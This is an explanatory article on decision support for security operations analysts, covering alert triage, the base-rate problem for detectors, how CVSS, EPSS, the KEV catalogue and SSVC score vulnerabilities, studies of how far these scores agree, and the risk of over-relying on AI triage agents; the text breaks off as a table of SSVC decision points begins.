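# AI-assisted decision support for security analysts: scores, decision trees, dashboards and over-reliance

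## What do security analysts decide, and which tools help them?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or hire an outside firm. The monitoring software produces more warnings than the staff can read, and the organisation has more known software flaws than it can repair at once. Security teams therefore rely on decision support software, which advises on what to look at or what to do but leaves the decision, at least formally, to a person. The older forms are numerical scores, decision trees and dashboards. The newest is the AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to gather evidence about a case and write a verdict on it.

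Crowley (2025) reported in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that SOCs most commonly have two to ten people and that 79% operate around the clock. (SANS Institute is a cybersecurity training company, and the software vendor Elastic sponsored the survey.) Staffing one position for all 168 hours of a week takes just over four full-time people, so even a ten-person team can keep only about two people on duty at a time.

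Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts do triage, deciding which alerts need attention and in what order. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders who have set off no alarm. The analysts work alongside security engineers, who maintain the detection systems, and a red team, which probes the organisation's own defences for blind spots. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a SOC manager or the chief information security officer (CISO) as overseeing all of this work.

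Two decisions recur in this work: whether an alert is a real attack, and which vulnerability to fix first.

### One alert, one vulnerability

Software generates alerts without human involvement. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors laptops and servers, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs and applies rules across them. Activity that matches a rule triggers an alert. Other software may then filter the alerts, merge related ones and put them in order. The first human decision is made by a Tier 1 analyst, who chooses which alert to open. The analyst then decides whether to close it as harmless or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who decides whether an attack succeeded and what to shut off.

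A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois shows what analysts have to decide. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the incident report and alert logs in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, after failed attempts on other machines, an attacker connected to a misconfigured database on an internal server. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious, and then used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The researchers' timeline includes about 1,100 alerts, all but one of them about that server. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed the malicious download and suspended related servers. The forensic work continued into late December. Analysts had to judge that the alerts belonged together,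 that they came from an attack rather than a scientist's badly written script, and that cutting off the server was worth the disruption.

Most alerts turn out to be routine. An analyst finds an ordinary cause, such as a scheduled backup, and closes the alert with a note. Some alerts never reach a person. Since 2020, NCSA has had a router that blocks certain offending addresses in real time. For those alerts, a person made the decision earlier, when writing the rule.

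A vulnerability follows a slower path. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a file-transfer product and reports it to the vendor. The vendor prepares a patch, and the flaw becomes public under a CVE, the standard identifier for a known software vulnerability. It soon receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also estimates the probability that someone somewhere will exploit it in the next 30 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

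Meanwhile, the organisation's scanner finds the product on, say, forty servers. A person has to decide whether attackers can reach those servers, what would break if one were compromised, and whether to patch tonight, wait for the next maintenance window, block access in the meantime or accept the risk. The people who run the servers, often outside the SOC, test and install the patch. A second scan confirms the fix, and somebody closes the ticket. Crowley's survey places vulnerability management among the supporting functions of a SOC, behind alert triage, detection and incident response.

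Analysts can check their decisions about alerts more reliably than their decisions about vulnerabilities, which matters for judging any tool that helps with either. An alert concerns something that has already happened, so a thorough enough investigation can usually settle it. A vulnerability decision depends on predicting what attackers will do. If a team leaves a flaw open for six months and nobody exploits it, the record won't show whether the team judged well or was lucky.

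### Four kinds of aid

CVSS and EPSS scores rank open vulnerabilities, but analysts need more than the ranking to decide how far down the list to go. Scores can also rank alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for triage, describes older systems that learned from analysts' past decisions to rank new alerts, and one that went further by automatically closing alerts it predicted an analyst would close.

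An analyst using a decision tree answers a few multiple-choice questions, and the combination of answers leads to an instruction on how urgently to act. The main example for vulnerabilities is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). If two analysts get different results, they can at least find the question they answered differently.

A dashboard displays information and leaves the analyst to interpret it. NCSA's analysts use one that combines network events, system logs and outside intelligence in real time. A survey by the research firm Omdia, presented in Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), found that analysts moved between 10.9 consoles on average.

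An AI agent does some of the investigating. It can look up an address, pull the logs from a laptop, check whether the user was travelling, and return a verdict with its reasons. The analyst then reviews a reasoned conclusion instead of a numerical score. Vendors differ in how much they let the agent do next. An executive at Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, told ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that its product runs in a read-only mode, so it collects evidence but cannot change anything. This limits the damage a wrong action could do, but a threat can still go unnoticed if the agent wrongly calls it harmless and nobody checks.

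Singh and colleagues, cited in *REFINE* (2026), found that SOC analysts use language models mainly to understand what they are looking at and seldom to make the triage decision. At the one security provider they studied, 31% of analysts' queries were about understanding commands. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a strange line of code does still has to decide whether it is an attack, and a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong decision, just as a wrong verdict can.

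### What the CISO decides

Analysts decide individual cases, while the CISO decides how many analysts there are, how much risk the organisation will carry and which decisions to hand to software. The CISO's choices often settle a case before an analyst sees it. If policy lets an agent close every low-severity alert, no Tier 1 analyst will catch the ones it closes by mistake. Switching off a noisy detection rule has a similar effect. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports a survey for Prophet Security, another seller of AI for SOCs, in which 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules or considered it because they lacked the people to investigate the results.

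In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 59% of security leaders said management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, compared with 32% of practitioners. When it announced the results, SANS Institute (2026) pointed out that the leaders also make the hiring decisions. A CISO who thinks the team has enough staff will have a different idea of how much AI output it can check than the people who would do the checking.

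### Errors, and why rare attacks make them worse

A false positive is a harmless case judged malicious, and a false negative is a malicious case judged harmless. A detector's precision is the share of the cases it flags that are malicious, and its recall is the share of malicious cases that it flags.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 events are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other events.

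| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90%. Precision is 9 out of about 59, or roughly 15%, so an analyst working through the flagged events will find about five false alarms for every attack. The general formula, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, is:

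precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Improving recall hardly raises precision here. A detector that caught all ten attacks would still have a precision of only 17%. Halving the original detector's false positive rate to 2.5% would raise its precision to 27%. If attacks were ten times rarer, at one in 1,000, the original detector's precision would fall below 2%. Overlooking the effect of how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson discussed it in his 2000 article *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on detection rules, still cites.

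Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of performance for the same reason. The detector in the example is right about 95% of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. The same problem arises when an AI agent reviews the 59 flagged events. An agent that called every one harmless would be correct in about 85% of cases and would miss every attack in the queue. An analyst who spot-checked a handful of its verdicts might well conclude that it was working well.

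Real alerts don't fit the table neatly, because people disagree about what a false positive is. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that NCSA's monitoring raised between 2018 and 2022. They classed 49% as benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% were associated with successful ones. Counting failed attacks as malicious therefore makes at least 27% of the alerts true positives, rather than almost none. The managed SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) counts an alert as a true positive when the investigation leads to an incident report, which it doesn't issue for most unsuccessful attacks. Any precision figure for a SOC tool is hard to interpret without knowing how true positives were counted.

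False negatives are harder to count because analysts don't record attacks they don't notice. NCSA was able to compare its alerts with forensic reports, and 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. This is a small sample and covers only one kind of sensor, but it shows that analysts can work through every alert and still miss attacks.

These terms apply to verdicts reached by either people or tools. Other terms describe how a person responds to a tool's verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the analyst misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, like the tenth attack in the table. In a commission error, the analyst acts on the tool's wrong advice, for example by cutting off a healthy payroll server that an agent has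 declared compromised. An agent's wrong verdict of "harmless" is hard to classify because it both fails to flag a problem and advises the analyst to close the case. If the analyst accepts that verdict, the result is a false negative.

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and found that they had learned to dread false positives in conventional SOC work. As the practitioners delegated more to language models, they worried more about attacks they would miss through over-reliance.

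### How many alerts, and how much AI

The best independent count of alerts also comes from NCSA, where network monitoring alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 a day for a SOC of nine people. NCSA is one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every SOC.

Most other figures come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Crogl, which makes an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey that TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarises. The Ponemon Institute questioned 649 practitioners in North America for that survey, according to CIO Dive. Omdia ran its survey for Microsoft, and the research firm ViB ran one for Prophet Security. Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), on Prophet Security's own site, gives more figures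 from the ViB survey. Vectra AI (2026), which makes detection software, surveyed 1,450 people, and Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* gives details. SANS Institute sells training rather than SOC software, but its survey has sponsors.

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Not investigated | AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl (TechSpective) | 649 | 4,330 | 63% | 57% of organisations with a SOC |
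| Omdia for Microsoft (Microsoft) | 300 | – | 42% | – |
| ViB for Prophet Security (IT-Online, Kohgadai) | 250 | about 100 (median) | 28% | 40% in daily work |
| Vectra AI (Techzine) | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% | 95% to some degree |
| Dropzone AI (ITPro) | – | – | 55% | 39% in full production |
| SANS 2026 (SANS Institute) | 444 | – | – | 79%; 36% in a defined workflow |

These surveys cannot all be measuring the same thing. Reported alert volumes probably differ partly because some surveys count raw sensor alerts and others count only the items that reach an analyst's queue, and a sensor may fire thousands of times for each of those items. Organisation size and the choice between mean and median will also account for some of the difference.

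"Investigated" can also mean very different amounts of work. In the Ponemon survey, seven people handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes. Two minutes allows only a quick look, unless software did most of the investigating, and a survey that counts quick looks will report a very different backlog from one that counts only full investigations.

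Some published figures are even less well supported. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the AI vendor TandemTrace, cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claims that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure appears in that survey's published report. The paper also calculates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every alert needs ten minutes of a person's time, and the NCSA data suggest that the great majority do not.

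Many SOCs probably leave a substantial share of their alerts unexamined, but the exact share and its trend are uncertain. Prophet Security's figure fell from around 40% in its 2025 survey, which Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* covered, to 28% in its 2026 survey. The two surveys used different samples, so a change in who answered could explain the drop as easily as better tools could.

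Adoption figures also vary with the question asked. Nearly everyone uses AI if a single assistant counts. Far fewer have made it part of a defined procedure, and SANS found analysts adopting AI tools individually, often with no organisational structure for validating the output, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reported. Vectra AI's respondents, 95% of whom use AI agents or assistants to some degree, estimated that AI handles 17% of their workload.

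## What do automated security scores measure, and how far do they agree?

For a single vulnerability, a scanner may show a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS score of 0.02 and no entry in the KEV catalogue. These results can all be correct, because CVSS rates how severe the flaw is technically, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next month, and the KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers are confirmed to have exploited.

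### From eight answers to a CVSS score

FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns and manages CVSS. To score a vulnerability under version 3.1, a person picks a value for each of eight base metrics. Every value except those for Scope carries a fixed numerical weight.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where an attacker can exploit the flaw | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
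| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68, High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can reach beyond the vulnerable component's security authority | Unchanged or Changed; selects the formula |
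| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The rater's choices form a vector string, in which AV:N, for example, means that the attack vector is Network. Take the vector for a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, easily, without an account and without tricking anyone. Scope is Unchanged, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. The arithmetic appears in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, or NVD). For this vector it runs:

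- combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148
- impact sub-score = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- exploitability sub-score = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

The formula rounds up to one decimal place and caps the score at 10. When Scope is Changed, it calculates impact differently and increases the sum by 8%, which would raise this vector's score to 10. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium.

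The decimal place in a CVSS score suggests more precision than the method has. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2018 objection that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. A score of 8 does not mean that a flaw is twice as severe as one that scores 4.

### What the base score leaves out

The base score covers only the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every organisation. A flaw that scores 9.8 on a payroll server gets the same score on a test machine that nobody outside the building can reach. The calculation leaves out the firewall in front of the server, the value of its data and the cost of taking it offline.

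CVSS version 3.1 has two optional groups of metrics for adapting the base score. Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as the availability of exploit code or a patch. Environmental metrics cover the organisation's own circumstances, so the organisation has to fill them in itself. Wunder and colleagues surveyed CVSS users and found that only 55% used either optional score at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them. FIRST insists that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, but 59% of the same group said their workplace used it to prioritise vulnerabilities.

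Version 4, which FIRST published in 2023, changed both the metrics and the defaults. It dropped Scope, so raters now judge the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the new base metrics also include Attack Requirements and distinguish passive from active user interaction. Threat metrics replaced the Temporal metrics, and a lookup table that experts helped build by comparing vulnerabilities replaced the formula. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, any Threat or Environmental metric left blank takes its most severe value.

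A version 4 score without local information is therefore a worst case by design, so FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding both kinds of metric. Someone still has to find out which of the forty servers matter and how an attacker could reach them, and the new version doesn't make that easier.

### EPSS and exploitation somewhere

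Since 2010, researchers have trained models to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, according to *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (Le, Chen and Babar, 2021). They learned early that published exploit code is a poor stand-in for real attacks, because attackers leave much of it unused. EPSS, which FIRST also publishes, aims to predict real attacks.

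*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which include the vendor, the vulnerability's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions online and publicly available exploit code. The model also uses records of exploitation from intrusion detection sensors and honeypots (decoy machines), and it learns which features went with exploitation in the past. FIRST recalculates the scores every day and lets anyone download them, but it doesn't publish the underlying data or the model, so an outsider can't fully work out why a score jumped overnight.

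An EPSS score of 0.02 predicts that attackers will exploit about 2% of the vulnerabilities with that score somewhere in the world within 30 days. An organisation with 1,000 different flaws scored at 0.01 should expect attackers to exploit about ten of them somewhere in the next month. How many of those ten are used against that particular organisation depends on whether attackers can reach the affected software, what protects it and who wants to get in. EPSS includes none of these factors. For most organisations, the chance of being attacked through any one flaw will be far below its score. An electricity company that knows a hostile state is probing its equipment has information that the model lacks, and may reasonably assume its risk is higher than the score.

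A month is also a short horizon for equipment that owners patch once a year. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) stretched the forecast to 365 days. If p is the chance of exploitation in 30 days, the chance of escaping it is 1 − p. A year contains 365/30, or about 12.2, such periods. Multiplying the chances of escape together and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

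yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

| 30-day EPSS | Over a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 3% | 31% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that the risk stays constant and that each month is independent of the last. Hellsten and colleagues call the first assumption naive, citing earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which the EPSS scores of an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed each day. The second is doubtful too, since attackers who have a working exploit tend to keep using it. If 100 vulnerabilities each had a score of 3%, and attackers exploited the same three every month and never the other 97, the monthly forecast would be exactly right all year, but only 3% of the group would be exploited that year, against the 31% in the table.

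The conversion is still useful for showing that a small monthly risk can add up over a year. It can't help anyone decide what to patch first, because yearly scores give the same order as monthly ones.

### The KEV catalogue as a record of the past

An entry in CISA's KEV catalogue does not include a probability, how often attackers exploit the flaw, or whether they still do. By the time CISA adds a flaw, there has usually been at least one victim.

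The catalogue is also small. In August 2023 it held 984 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs, according to Hellsten and colleagues. They add that it focuses on federal systems and that requirements such as vendor acknowledgement and an available patch can keep dangerous flaws out. A listing is a strong reason to act, but a missing entry is only weak evidence of safety, because attacks may have gone unnoticed or the flaw may not have qualified. These gaps also affect research, because most tests of scoring systems treat the catalogue as the answer key.

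### What a confidence score on an alert means

EPSS has a published definition, but when a detection product marks an alert "92% confidence", it is often unclear what the 92% refers to. It may be the raw output of a classifier, a rank among recent alerts or a number that the vendor assigned to a rule.

A security score is calibrated if it matches how often alerts turn out to be malicious, so that about 90% of the alerts scored at 90% are malicious. A model can rank alerts very well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score from a calibrated model would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities too low.

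Base rates are a common cause of the problem. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on a set of examples that is half malicious and half harmless, and on that set its scores are perfectly calibrated. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Since the training odds were even, the evidence in the alert must be worth a factor of nine. In a SOC where 1% of events are malicious, the odds before looking at the evidence are 1 to 99:

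9 × 1/99 = 0.091, or a probability of about 8%

The same alert with the same "90%" score is malicious about one time in twelve. An analyst who reads the score as a probability will greatly overestimate the chance that the alert is malicious, even though the model is working exactly as the vendor trained it to.

When a language model writes "high confidence" under its verdict, that label needs the same check, because the model generates it like the rest of its text. The team can group past cases by stated confidence and count how many verdicts in each group were right. This only works if analysts also investigate a sample of the cases that the tool closed with high confidence. Otherwise the team will know the outcomes of escalated alerts but almost nothing about the rest.

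### The same flaw, scored by different people

A tool that calculates CVSS scores can only be as consistent as the human judgements entered into it. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each, from a pool of eight. They focused on three metrics that experienced raters had told them cause arguments, so the results probably overstate disagreement about CVSS as a whole.

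One of the eight was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker triggers with a malicious PDF. About 60% of the raters chose Local as the attack vector, because the bug is in software on the victim's machine. The other 40% chose Network, because the file arrives by email or from the web. Local is the value in FIRST's examples. Choosing Network instead raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8 if everything else stays the same.

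Agreement on Scope was worse, and barely better than chance. Whatever the vulnerability, about 60% of raters chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. For an SQL injection flaw in a Cisco product, NVD's vector gives a score of 7.2 (High), and changing only Scope raises it to 9.1 (Critical). In an organisation that patches Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month, that difference would determine how soon the flaw is patched.

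At least one rater worked backwards, and admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector arbitrarily to force a low score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. Most of them (68%) gave at least one vulnerability a different severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed category. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Raters who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it.

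Most participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues knew that CVSS scores differ from one rater to another and still considered CVSS useful. That is defensible if they use the score to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one, but much less so if a policy depends on the difference between 8.9 and 9.0. Version 4 removed Scope and refined User Interaction, two of the three metrics in the study. The study tested only version 3.1, so it doesn't show whether raters agree more after these changes.

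### Four systems, 600 vulnerabilities

Koscinski and colleagues scored 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday releases between April and July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, and compared the results. The Exploitability Index is a research score that combines a neural network's analysis of the vulnerability description with how often attackers have exploited the product before. (Microsoft has an unrelated rating with the same name, and Hellsten and colleagues confuse the two.) SSVC's result depends partly on how much the affected system matters to the organisation, so the researchers calculated it separately for low, medium and high importance.

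Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties often made the lists much longer than 100. CVSS gave so many vulnerabilities the same score that its "top 20" contained 198 of them. SSVC's top 20 contained 279 in the high-importance setting, and EPSS's top 50 contained 102. Four random lists of about these lengths would share two or three vulnerabilities, so five is not much better than chance.

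The study's results for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, are less convincing. Kappa was close to zero for every pair of systems, but the researchers calculated it by dividing each scale into equal bands and checking whether both systems put a vulnerability in the same band. Most EPSS scores are close to zero, because attackers exploit few vulnerabilities in any given month, while most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale. The two would rarely share a band even if they ranked every vulnerability identically. The rank correlations are a fairer test, and they showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

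The systems also produced very different workloads. More than half of the 600 vulnerabilities fell into the top three CVSS bands, compared with four for EPSS. Thirteen of the 600 were in the KEV catalogue. The top CVSS bands included twelve of these, but a team following them would have had to patch over 300 flaws. Fewer than 4% of those flaws were in the catalogue, compared with about 2% of all 600. One of the four that EPSS ranked highest was in the catalogue, so a team patching only those four would have missed the other twelve.

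### Did EPSS see the attacks coming?

For a larger test, the same team took all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the KEV catalogue and looked up their EPSS scores at the start of each month before CISA listed them.

| EPSS before the KEV listing | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 0.5 or more | 244 | 19.9% |
| Reached 0.9 or more | 102 | 8.3% |
| No score at all | 275 | 22.4% |

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool for real-world exploitation". Their results support a narrower claim, because a test that includes only exploited vulnerabilities measures recall at a chosen threshold and can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each score 0.05 and attackers exploit 50 of them, the probabilities are accurate, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all 50.

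Attackers were probably exploiting many of the unscored vulnerabilities before or around publication, which no system that scores published CVEs can forecast. Monthly snapshots will also have missed some late rises in scores. The data end in December 2024, before FIRST released version 4 of EPSS in 2025, so the test doesn't cover the current model.

The result still matters for setting a patching rule, because a team that waited for EPSS to reach 0.5 would have had no warning for about four in five of these vulnerabilities. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also added more patches to the queue. A fair test of EPSS would report the number of vulnerabilities caught and patches added at several thresholds.

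### A power grid with 659 records

Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on industrial equipment. They built a simplified version of the network that attackers used in 2015 to cut power for as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and collected 659 vulnerability records for its systems and software. They scored the records with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a proprietary threat score from Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six researchers.

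SSVC labelled 621 of the 659 records Track, its least urgent category. It labelled 9 Track*, 27 Attend and 2 Act. Either nearly all of these flaws can wait for routine maintenance or the decision tree fails to separate them, and we can't tell which from the study. The researchers derived the inputs by rule from CVSS metrics, lists of exploited vulnerabilities and each machine's position in the network, rather than having operators assess the vulnerabilities. With 94% of the records in one category, a weak correlation between SSVC and the other systems was almost inevitable.

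They also found large differences between versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. Among the 113 vulnerabilities with both scores, the base score differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 at most. The mean exploitability sub-score was 8.26 in version 2 and 2.89 in version 3, mostly because the scale runs to 10 in version 2 and only to about 3.9 in version 3. The rankings were close, with a correlation of 0.86.

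EPSS and IronMiner also correlated well, at 0.77. IronMiner's developers trained it to predict which vulnerabilities are in the KEV catalogue. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and a 7 means that a vulnerability ranks above 70% of all CVEs. Readers could easily mistake this for a 70% chance of attack. Only about 0.5% of CVEs are in the catalogue, so at most about one in sixty of the CVEs scoring 7 or more can be in it. The paper reports that IronMiner correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat vulnerabilities in the catalogue, but gives no figure for false alarms.

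Hellsten and colleagues set out to study the operational consequences of choosing one system over another. They compared distributions and correlations, but did not show that a defender using one score would have stopped an attack that a defender using another would have missed.

### Does disagreement mean that a score is wrong?

Hellsten and colleagues reply that disagreement between the systems need not mean any of them is wrong, because they capture different dimensions of risk. Koscinski and colleagues, who are more critical, make much the same point. CVSS rates how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC recommends what to do now. If CVSS and EPSS scores were perfectly correlated, one of the two systems would be redundant. A dangerous flaw may hold little interest for attackers, so a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.02 can both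 be correct.

This is a good explanation for the low correlation between CVSS and EPSS. It doesn't explain the results of the Wunder study, where people used the same system to answer the same questions about the same flaw and gave different scores, so at least some of those scores were wrong.

EPSS and the Exploitability Index are both supposed to reflect the likelihood of exploitation, but their top-100 lists shared fewer than 20 of the 600 vulnerabilities, and two random lists of that length would share about 17. Their training data may explain the difference. The Exploitability Index was trained on databases of exploits and EPSS on observed attacks, so the Exploitability Index may be better at predicting whether someone will write an exploit than whether anyone will use it. A buyer comparing the two "exploitability" scores could not tell this from the numbers.

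### The case for combining scores

If each system captures part of the risk, combining them seems the obvious next step. Hellsten and colleagues propose two formulas. One is a weighted sum:

risk = w₁ × CVSS + w₂ × EPSS + w₃ × SSVC

The weights add up to 1, and SSVC's categories become numbers: Track is 2, Track* is 5, Attend is 8 and Act is 10. The other formula multiplies:

priority = CVSS × (SSVC / 10) × (1 + EPSS)

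In this invented example, vulnerability A has a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS score of 0.02 and the label Track, while vulnerability B has 6.5, 0.90 and Attend. The weighted sums below multiply EPSS by 10 to put it on the same scale as the other inputs. The published formula doesn't include this step, and without it EPSS would hardly affect the result.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.0 | 7.8 |
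| 80% CVSS, 10% each for the others | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Multiplied | 2.0 | 9.9 |

Which flaw comes first depends on the weights, which people choose by judgement. The multiplied version has no visible weights, but its designers made the same kind of choice when they assigned numbers to the SSVC labels. They describe CVSS as the formula's anchor, but the SSVC numbers influence the result more than EPSS does. Moving from Track to Act multiplies the priority by five, while EPSS can at most double it. Some information is also counted twice, because evidence of exploitation affects both EPSS and SSVC, and both use CVSS metrics among their inputs.

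Hellsten and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas are unvalidated heuristics and leave testing to later work. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging scores at all, because it may amplify noise. They would prefer that organisations interpret scores according to how critical each system is.

Their objection shouldn't extend to every combination. EPSS and IronMiner are both composites that include CVSS metrics, but their developers fitted the weights to a record of past exploitation, so others can check the results against what attackers do next. A team that wants its own composite could run it on last year's vulnerabilities and compare its ranking with the flaws that later caused trouble, or at least try several sets of weights and see which vulnerabilities stay at the top. Without such a test, a composite reflects only its designers' priorities. Those may be sensible, but showing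 the separate scores would make it easier for an analyst to see why one flaw outranks another.

### Where the scores come from

The score an analyst sees may come from any of several organisations. Microsoft's own security team set the CVSS scores for the 600 Patch Tuesday vulnerabilities, and NVD republished them. NVD's analysts have scored other flaws themselves. NIST sharply slowed its analysis of new CVEs in February 2024, and that May CISA began publishing its own CVSS and SSVC assessments for some of them. Because raters disagree so much, a change of scorer could shift an organisation's priorities even if the flaws stayed the same.

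Some vulnerabilities also lack an EPSS score. FIRST updates EPSS daily, but when Koscinski and colleagues collected scores on the day of the July 2024 release, 142 of their 600 vulnerabilities had none. Teams most need help with newly published flaws, but software that sorts a missing score as zero will put any without a score at the bottom of the list.

Older flaws often lack a score from the newer versions of CVSS. In 2026, Hellsten and colleagues still described version 3.1 as the most widely accepted and version 4 as emerging. Of their 659 records from the power grid, 647 had a version 2 score and only 125 had a version 3 score. A single list of that network's vulnerabilities, sorted by CVSS score, would mix numbers from two different formulas unless somebody had separated them first.

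## How does a contextual decision tree lead from a vulnerability to an action?

CVSS scores don't include a recommended action, so analysts often treat every flaw at or above a fixed score, such as 7.0, as urgent. If several hundred flaws meet that threshold, the team still has to decide which to address first.

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) decision tree gives an instruction instead. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*.

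A tree also doesn't need weights, as a composite score does. Its designer decides what a team should do when, for example, attackers are exploiting a serious flaw in an important system. People who know the organisation can debate that decision directly.

The best action also depends on who is acting. A supplier decides how soon to write a patch, and a deployer decides how soon to install it. A coordinator such as CISA, which passes warnings between them, decides whom to alert and how urgently. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* therefore describes SSVC as a tree that suppliers and deployers can each adapt. For example, a question about exposure only makes sense for the deployer, because a supplier usually can't know which of its customers' servers face the internet.

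### Four questions and 36 combinations

CISA (2022) published a guide to its own tree, which it designed for federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure operators. The tree has four decision points.

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Answers |
|---|---|---|
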